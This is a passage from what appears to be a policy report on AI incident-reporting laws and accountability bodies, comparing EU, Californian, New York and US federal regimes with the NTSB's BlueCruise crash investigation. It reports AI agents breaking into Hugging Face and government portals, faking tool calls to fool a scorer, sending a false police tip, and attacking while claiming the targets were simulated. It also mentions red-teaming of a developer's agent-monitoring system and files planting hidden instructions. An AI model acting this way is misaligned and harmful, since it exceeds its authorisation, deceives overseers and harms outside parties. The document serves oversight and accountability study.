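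| EU code of practice (the most capable general-purpose models) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The provider sends updates and a final report |
| California, SB 53 | Any of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority | The office writes an anonymised annual summary |
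| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same four as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office reports annually |
| US federal practices (voluntary) | Control incidents and near misses | None | Two federal agencies, after any report that the law requires | The developer writes an after-action report |

### The European duties

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up a monitoring plan. For as long as people use the system, the provider must then collect and analyse data on its performance to check whether the system still complies with the Act. This is closer to evaluation than most monitoring duties, because the provider has to compare the data with a standard. But the provider judges its own product and doesn't have to publish the result.

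Article 73 applies after a serious incident that a system has caused directly or indirectly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it leaves out near misses. If an agent almost shut down a hospital's power supply but a technician stopped it in time, the provider would not have to report it. After a reportable incident, the provider must also investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities.

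Article 73 will probably produce few reports before December 2027 because the EU has postponed its high-risk duties. Even after that, it won't cover many agents, because agents aren't necessarily high-risk systems, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out.

Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights outside the developer's control. Under the code, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It also keeps the documentation for at least five years, so a company that follows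 the code should still have its evidence if a victim discovers the damage late.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

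The report can be very short. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it must include the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. A developer could meet those requirements without sending the agent's instructions or any of its transcript, so an official who wanted to know why the incident happened would have to ask for more information.

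Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. By default, they must do so every three months, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law firm O'Melveny says the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Members of the public can also report catastrophic-risk incidents. This may matter more than it seems, because automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But the public can't get incident reports through public-records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The state shares the reports with the legislature and the governor, possibly after redacting them.

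New York's RAISE Act originally tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later replaced this with California's definition. When the governor signed the bill in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. California usually allows 15 days. The shorter limit won't produce more kinds of report, because both states list the same reportable events.

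### When the clock starts

All these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident. A Claude model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and Anthropic didn't notice for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Anthropic told the police in early October. Hoefer notes that the police complained of a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. If SB 53 had covered the event, Anthropic would still have met a 15-day deadline, because nearly all the delay came before discovery.

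A short reporting deadline therefore achieves little unless developers must also look for incidents. A developer that reviews 0.2% of its agents' sessions will discover fewer incidents than one that reviews every session, so it will have fewer to report. An authority that counted only reports might conclude that the developer that reviewed less was safer.

The deadlines also cover notifying authorities, not notifying the owners of the systems that agents enter. According to TechRadar's article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach of an Australian government portal. The article's writer co-founded Mitiga, a security company with a commercial interest in victims being worried, but victims can reasonably complain about delays this long.

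### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his answer, along with a statement from the office that the law isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

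| Category in SB 53 | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or injury | No reported injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents, but there was no reported injury | No |
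| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Agents faked tool calls in some of their transcripts | Arguable |

Snow is clearly right about the first three, though the fourth is harder to judge. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which would exclude the attack altogether. But the wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so an agent that faked its records there was doing something the test wasn't meant to provoke.

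OpenAI could argue that its agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not the company, and that some small, obvious fakes didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Those are decent arguments, and Snow's conclusion may well hold. But the outside investigators didn't publish the finding about faked tool calls until late August, more than two weeks after he spoke, so someone in the state government should probably have looked at the question again.

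Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the hearing, worried that nobody could tell whether any company was complying with SB 53. Because the reports are closed to the public, outsiders can't easily distinguish a year without critical incidents from one in which companies failed to report them.

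OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published on 18 September 2026, but this doesn't prove that it had to. Article 73 wouldn't have applied, because the agents were taking a hacking test and weren't part of a high-risk product. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better. Even so, OpenAI may not have had to report, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the Act's duties fall on providers that put models on the EU market.

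GovAI points out that the EU regime doesn't require an independent external investigation, nor does it require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The outside inquiry at OpenAI took place because the company agreed to it.

New York's law wasn't yet in force, and its definition would have led to the same argument as California's. The attack would easily meet the new federal definition of a control incident, but the agencies published that definition three months after the attack, and applying it is voluntary.

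### The federal steps of October and November 2026

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI. Within a week the group told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair the harm. It warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

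According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the Force called this a national security duty and not a voluntary step, but nobody had specified how the government would check compliance or what sanctions it might impose. A company that ignored the demand would anger the White House, which is a real deterrent, but it would be hard to say which law the company had broken. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* therefore seems premature in treating the demand as the end of voluntary reporting.

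At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the White House AI task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the group is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

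#### The ten voluntary practices

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. They go much further on evidence than the state laws do. Under the practices, developers should preserve the model's weights and intermediate versions, the test environment, network logs, reasoning, and tool calls that the system rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the original model's family should cross-check them. The inquiry at OpenAI would have benefited from this cross-check because it relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts.

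Before restarting its agents, a developer should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The developer should also record why it decided to restart and what risk it accepted.

After making any reports the law requires, developers can share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the final practice is to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

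A control incident has to involve "uninstructed" actions, and the agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker directed it through hidden text. In the deletion case, sufficiently significant deletions would count as a control incident if the agent had misread an instruction, but not if it had followed hidden instructions in a planted file. This distinction makes sense for studying how agents go wrong by themselves, but it is awkward for reporting because the company can't tell which happened until it has investigated. A practical rule would be for companies to report the event before classifying it.

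The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST body that receives these reports, may not be able to do much with them. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could soften unwelcome findings.

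#### Relief from liability

In November, officials on the Force switched from threats to incentives. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that they urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious ones.

Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the beneficiaries differently, as companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. On that reading, the relief would protect Hugging Face and do little for OpenAI. Both accounts describe the relief as a recommendation to agencies. The recommendation wouldn't by itself stop a victim from suing.

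### GovAI's diagnosis and proposals

GovAI's brief starts from the observation that several places already had reporting rules when the incidents of 2026 took place, yet the public learned of them from other sources. These were independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies themselves and the companies that agents had broken into. The brief concludes that the rules don't reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to make other systems safer. It recommends seven changes:

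1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, so that people can tell which agent did what.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

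The second change would cover most of the incidents that prompted the brief. The fifth would fill a gap in every case so far, since an investigator can do little with a report of a few lines if the developer has deleted the transcripts.

#### Too many reports

The first change is the most disputed. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the field's open problems, and a loose definition could give the authority more reports than it can handle. Suppose a product has 10 million sessions a month, and an agent slightly exceeds its instructions in one of every 2,000. A law that covered all these cases would produce 5,000 reports a month from that product alone. Reading them at half an hour each would take about 16 people working full time.

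Other industries use more than one kind of incident report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents, examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including how they combine mandatory reporting above a threshold with voluntary channels. An AI law could require a full report when an agent knowingly enters someone else's system, and a monthly count of lesser breaches. If developers also reported the number of sessions, officials could calculate how often breaches occur per session.

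Regulators have good reason to accept some extra reading from near-miss reports. Deaths caused by a software agent may be very rare for years, and a regulator that waits for them will have almost nothing to learn from. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses to detect problems, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

#### Burden and duplication

A developer may soon have to report a single event to California, New York, the EU and the US federal government, under different deadlines and definitions. At least in California, investigating an event properly costs more than filing the forms, but a careful developer would presumably investigate anyway.

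Duplication is easier to fix. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, though the voluntary practices don't look like an adequate substitute because they impose no obligation or deadline. Common formats would also help. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists common formats among its recommendations. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine what information AI incident reports need.

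#### Confidentiality

Incident reports can contain trade secrets, personal data and instructions for repeating an attack, so California keeps them confidential and publishes an anonymised annual summary. This protects companies well, but other developers may have to wait up to a year to learn from an incident, and the summary may omit details they need. The anonymity is also weak, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and journalists will often recognise the incident.

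Several developers have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share sensitive details about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with one another. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how companies use it are unclear. A private exchange could work well for technical fixes, but outsiders can't use it to judge the developers. It would be better for developers to promptly publish a short account of every serious incident and withhold only the dangerous details.

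#### Legal exposure

Hoefer explains that companies hesitate to be candid because a good report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to prove. Lawyers already advise companies with this risk in mind. The National Law Review article suggests that companies carry out investigations and after-action reports under their lawyers' direction where appropriate, to keep them privileged, meaning that a court usually can't force the company to hand them over. The advice is sensible for a client, but following it could hide the most useful documents from everyone else.

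Safe harbours are the usual remedy when fear of liability discourages reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed in 2024 that regulation should protect developers from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. In a long-running American aviation scheme, pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

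Protecting companies from liability for incidents they report could let them injure someone and escape responsibility by filing a report. A narrower protection, which only stops courts from using the report as evidence, would avoid most of this problem because the victim could still sue and rely on the logs, emails and testimony. But companies may consider the narrower protection too weak to justify the risk of reporting. Nobody has yet tried either version on AI developers, which is presumably why GovAI recommends a pilot.

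### Who has to reach a conclusion

None of these regimes requires an independent body to decide whether an AI system or its developer behaved acceptably and to give reasons. Article 73 comes closest among the laws, because the provider has to assess the risk and correct it, and a market surveillance authority can order further measures. But the provider both files the report and carries out the investigation.

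In California, Snow's answer is the closest thing to an official judgement on the Hugging Face attack, and it settled only whether OpenAI owed the state a report. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation, which could lead to a much fuller judgement, but he chose to open it, and another attorney general might not have. A penalty under SB 53 would depend on whether a company had broken the Act's requirements, such as the duty to report, and a developer that reported a terrible incident on the fourteenth day would have met the deadline for that.

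The federal practices do include something like a verdict in the written decision to restart. If OpenAI had followed them in early July, someone senior at the company would have had to record why it was safe to resume testing so soon after the outage, so the judgement would still have been OpenAI's own.

GovAI's proposals would considerably improve the evidence. Independent investigators with preserved data could establish what OpenAI's staff knew before the tests were restarted. But nobody would have to judge from those facts whether a careful developer would have restarted the tests, unless lawmakers also named a standard and someone to apply it.

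## Who gives the verdict

The head of IT could judge the deletion case fastest, because she has the log, the folder permissions and the backups. But if her staff put the shortcut in the folder, she would be judging her own department. An outside reviewer wouldn't have that conflict but would have to ask her for the log. Most bodies that could judge an AI system similarly lack either independence or direct access to the evidence, and several can't make anyone act on their verdict.

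| Who judges | Access to evidence | Independence | Power to compel | Published reasons | Effect of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own reviewers | Fullest | None | Over its own staff | If it chooses | It can change or withdraw the model at once |
| Invited outsiders | What the developer grants | Partial | None | Usually, with redactions | None |
| Licensed verification organisations | What the law and the contract require | Depends on who chooses and pays them | They can refuse a certificate | Depends on the law | May affect who wins a lawsuit |
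| Regulators | What they demand, within their remit | From the developer, though not always from politics | Yes | Often | Orders and fines |
| Courts | What the parties obtain from each other | High | Yes | If the case reaches judgment | Binds the parties |
| Accident investigators | Broad, but often with the manufacturer's help | High | Yes, for evidence | Yes | Recommendations only |

### The developer's own reviewers

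A developer can run experiments on its model that outsiders can't run without permission. Anthropic ran several after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that reading and now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

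Researchers tested those words by restarting the models at chosen points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they were given. When the evidence made it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better, becoming much less likely to go ahead when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

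The experiments also weakened the favourable verdict on Anthropic's research model, which had stopped its attack on its own. In most reruns it carried on, so the company now suspects that the original stop was luck. A reviewer with only the transcript could not have discovered this.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a harsher verdict on its model than its first one. But it had based the first on weaker evidence and released it in a hurry to inform the public. Outside scrutiny also helped, since staff found the fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR. A company has less reason to recheck its evidence if it expects no outsider to read it.

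### Outsiders whom the developer invites

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins independently. The terms look much wider than those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face inquiry. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR's *Updates* list, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes no result from this investigation, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits the Hugging Face report.

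METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For one review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In a later review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 substantially enabling a catastrophe through its own misconduct was "very low but not negligible". But METR considered several of the supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

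So the absence of incidents made METR's verdict more favourable, although Anthropic's monitoring has weaknesses. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises are some of the best evidence that invited outsiders can find faults a company has missed.

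Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the plan to restart OpenAI's tests in July while there was still time to object, whereas METR's investigators arrived three weeks later.

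Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for months may come to share their assumptions. A pledge from the company also gives evaluators no right to stay after they publish something unwelcome. The arrangement would be stronger if a contract or law specified what they may see and publish, and when the company may send them away.

### Verifiers with a licence

Lawmakers in California, Illinois and Connecticut have considered independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI developers against a standard. California's bill SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve these bodies and given developers they certified a defence in some injury lawsuits.

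A certificate would be a proper verdict, but one issued before release can't account for what happens afterwards. The verifier would also need the monitoring records and the power to suspend the certificate if it found a serious problem in them. Otherwise, a developer could receive 50 complaints about deleted invoices, keep them to itself, and use the certificate as protection against the customers it had failed to warn.

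If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the firms that issued bonds paid for the ratings. A state could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning verifiers itself, or by withdrawing approval from verifiers whose certified systems keep causing incidents.

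### Regulators and committees

The EU's AI Act separates expert advice from enforcement. It set up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the office a formal alert. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

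The panel can't order any of this, and the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. The panel also relies on the Commission to get information from companies. But the panel's advice goes to a body that can enforce it, which METR can't count on. These powers, like the duty to report, may not cover models that a developer has never put on the EU market.

The United States has no regulator with general authority over AI, but existing agencies can investigate parts of a case. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive conduct. National Law Review advises companies that product materials, terms of service and even public testimony can become relevant in an investigation. The commission may therefore find it easier to judge whether a developer described its controls honestly than whether the controls were good enough.

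Members of Congress have also asked questions. Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack in a letter about a planned subcommittee investigation, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another letter, carried by Capitol Releases, included a question about whether OpenAI had withheld information from METR and Redwood's inquiry. A committee can embarrass a company and subpoena records, but its conclusions are not binding, and its members may care more about holding a good hearing than making careful findings.

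### Courts

A court can order a developer to hand over transcripts and make its engineers answer questions under oath. The court's judgment binds the parties and normally comes with reasons. A court may also be the only route to compensation for someone an AI system has harmed.

But a court waits for somebody to sue or prosecute, and then decides only what the law makes relevant. The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI may bring internal records into the open, but the court will judge only the family's claims, not the product's whole record. Many lawsuits settle, usually without a finding about what happened. The company in the deletion case probably wouldn't sue over invoices that IT restored in three hours.

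### The BlueCruise investigation

Accident investigators can demand evidence, and they publish their reasons, but they don't punish anyone. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in this way. Its recent work on partly automated cars shows how well the approach works for software.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. In San Antonio, the car struck a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, the car hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both of their drivers. Neither Ford recorded any braking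 or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

#### The evidence

Investigators had data from the cars' recording modules, data the cars sent to Ford, police photographs, body-camera footage and laser scans of the damage, but important parts were missing. The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car didn't capture the crash, and the data sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before the crash. In Philadelphia the module saved only the last two seconds.

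Ford suggested that the San Antonio module might have lost power. Investigators checked this against police photographs and footage, which showed the car's hazard lights still flashing after the crash, so the car evidently had power. The NTSB reports that it could not determine why the recording failed. An investigator with only Ford's account might have accepted its explanation.

The NTSB needed Ford's help and a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system to read the BlueCruise data. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on.

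In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the camera that watches the driver's eyes recorded him looking at the car's central screen three times, for between 1 and 1.6 seconds each time. Between those glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. These looks at the road were too short for him to recognise a stopped car as a hazard, but each one reset the timer for the distraction alert, so the system classed him as attentive.

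#### The causes

The NTSB distinguishes the probable cause of a crash from factors that contributed to it.

In San Antonio the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, because he was distracted and relied too much on the automation. The car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its driver's drinking. In Philadelphia the probable cause was again the driver's failure to respond, because she was distracted, probably by a phone, and impaired by alcohol, possibly with cannabis adding to the impairment. Her speed also contributed, as did Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed management with BlueCruise. The car could be set to cruise at up to 20 mph above the limit, and BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving in work zones.

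The NTSB also worked out how much better braking could have helped. A newer federal standard, which most new cars must meet from September 2029, requires them to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph. If the San Antonio car had begun to brake at the distance needed to stop from that speed, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. According to a study that the NTSB cites, the lower speed would have cut the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

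Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Ford's statement, which addressed whether the system worked as designed, doesn't contradict the findings of the NTSB, which asked whether the design was good enough.

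The NTSB had no binding American standard for that second question. It listed the lack of federal guidance among its findings, and pointed to stricter driver-monitoring tests used in Europe and by the insurers' institute. Its verdict of "inadequate" is therefore a value judgement made without a fixed threshold, but the NTSB explains its reasons at length, so Ford or anyone else can dispute them.

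#### The recommendations and the missing data rules

The NTSB issued six new recommendations. It asked Ford to make BlueCruise require automatic emergency braking, limit speeding more tightly and detect a series of short distractions. It asked the Department of Transportation to publish guidelines for partial automation. The other recommendations went to NHTSA, the car safety regulator, and cover driver monitoring, recording of automation data and automatic notice to the manufacturer after a crash.

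The last of these responds to Ford's surprising delay in learning of two crashes. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was in use. But Ford's cars didn't transmit whether their airbags had gone off. The company learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it.

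From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the national total, while nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents through data sent by its cars. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes.

American law doesn't require cars to record what their automation was doing. The NTSB asked for such rules in 2017, after a fatal crash, and by 2020 it had rated the response unacceptable. NHTSA later planned to start work on the matter but dropped the plan in 2025. In 2026 the NTSB closed its old recommendations as failures and issued new ones. Since 2022, the EU has required new car models to record the state of their safety systems.

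#### Why the NTSB can't order a recall

PolicyRisk explains that the NTSB can't write regulations, issue fines or compel anyone to act, so its influence depends on the quality of its work and on public pressure. Congress gave NHTSA the power to order a recall. Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending and would review the recommendations.

The Transportation Secretary must answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing but may refuse them. Shepardson reported that one NTSB member, Thomas Chapman, accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance. Nine years of largely unsuccessful requests for better crash data suggest that good findings and a published verdict aren't always enough to bring about change.

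### Proposals for an AI investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) want a similar federal body for AI. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the attack did so with OpenAI's consent.

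The proposed investigator could compel documents and testimony. It would have staff able to examine the systems involved and could bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, the proposal would allow investigations only on clear triggers and limit them to the incident in question. Some confidential information would have legal protection, and one agency would have priority so that a company didn't face several inquiries at once.

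METR's own proposal, from July 2026, focuses on what investigators would need to find out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* describes two sets of questions. The first is about the behaviour itself, including which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second is about causes and remedies, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work.

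To answer them, METR wants independent researchers to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents.

In a deeper inquiry, the developer would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests starting with a narrower one so that the basic facts can be published sooner. At OpenAI, METR couldn't run the main model or examine the training.

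Arnold and Llerena's proposal covers who could force a company to cooperate, and METR's covers what the cooperation would have to include. A subpoena for documents wouldn't be enough, because investigators can't rerun a model with documents alone. The law would also need to let them run experiments, most likely on the developer's own computers.

They may clash over scope. A rule strictly limiting investigations to the incident could exclude METR's search for earlier cases in training, such as the message boards that OpenAI's agents had used since May. The NTSB's investigators, who had no such limit, started with two crashes and ended up examining how every manufacturer reports such incidents.

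### Candour or accountability

The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents, and leaves blame and damages to others. Ford was a formal party to the NTSB's San Antonio investigation, along with the city's police. American law bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but allows the use of the investigators' separate factual reports. A manufacturer can therefore help to explain a fault with less fear that the official conclusion will be used against it in court.

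The BlueCruise case partly supports this argument, because Ford had recorded most of the useful information voluntarily and investigators depended on the company to read the data. If Ford expected every record to become evidence against it, it might record less. An AI developer could likewise decide not to keep its agents' written reasoning. Protection from blame is one way to avoid this. GovAI recommends another, a duty to keep records, which doesn't require victims to give anything up.

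The opposing argument is that a system built on candour can leave nobody answerable. The driver in Philadelphia faces a pending criminal case for homicide while driving under the influence, according to Particle News. When the NTSB published its report, two years after the crashes, Ford faced recommendations it could decline and investigations that NHTSA hadn't finished. The driver was probably more culpable than Ford, but she could not prevent Ford's system from classifying another inattentive driver as attentive.

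The problem would be worse with agents. At Hugging Face, nobody told the agents to attack, so there was no equivalent of a drunk driver for a court to convict. If investigators didn't assign responsibility and no regulator had the power to do so, the developer could read the report and carry on as before.

The NTSB's approach still seems the better starting point, provided that a second body is required to give the verdict, because otherwise the developer would judge itself. Investigators could pass their factual findings to a regulator, which would decide within a fixed time whether the developer had met a stated standard, and would publish its reasons.

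### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Aviation is the usual model for proposals of this kind. The law requires aircraft to carry recorders, and investigators know in advance roughly what those will contain. AI models, by contrast, are proprietary, and each company keeps different records. In the BlueCruise investigation, the NTSB got the data Ford had, which suggests that secrecy need not prevent an investigation. The harder problem was that Ford had never recorded some of the data investigators needed.

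Speed is a greater difficulty. The BlueCruise report came out 25 months after the crashes, but the cars were still on the road, so the findings mattered to their owners. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in 25 months, and a recommendation about the old one may help nobody. METR's idea of a quick first inquiry followed by a longer one would help. An AI investigator would also need the power to stop a developer from deleting or altering a model while an inquiry was open.

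Software is easier to investigate than an aircraft in one respect. Researchers who still have access to the same version of a model can rerun it many times with one thing changed, which investigators can't do with a plane crash.

The shortage of investigators may be the most serious limit. Whitford (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* that a White House official said the federal team assessing advanced models could "certainly benefit" from more resources but that hiring was difficult. The same few outsiders therefore do much of the work. Between March and November 2026, METR published six pieces of work on Anthropic, including four reviews of its risk reports and a pre-release evaluation of a model.

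That experience makes METR well qualified to investigate the break-ins, but it also means METR needs Anthropic's goodwill for its next review. METR's investigators admitted to a similar pressure when writing about OpenAI. If METR worked under contract to a federal investigator, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, a company couldn't refuse it access to an incident because of what METR had written about the last one. The company could still exclude METR from the voluntary reviews that keep METR's staff familiar with the models.

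## Evidence that was held but not assessed or acted on

Even an investigator with full legal powers must first learn that something happened. The company that runs the system often holds the first evidence. That evidence may go no further because nobody reads it, or because somebody reads it and then does too little or gives more weight to something else.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public statistics on a web portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers and reached no personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company learned of the breach in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed a publicly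 available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September, and on 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. The reports give only the month in which OpenAI discovered it, so it could have taken OpenAI anywhere from 44 to 74 of those days to notice the breach, and the remaining 10 to 40 to tell anyone in Australia.

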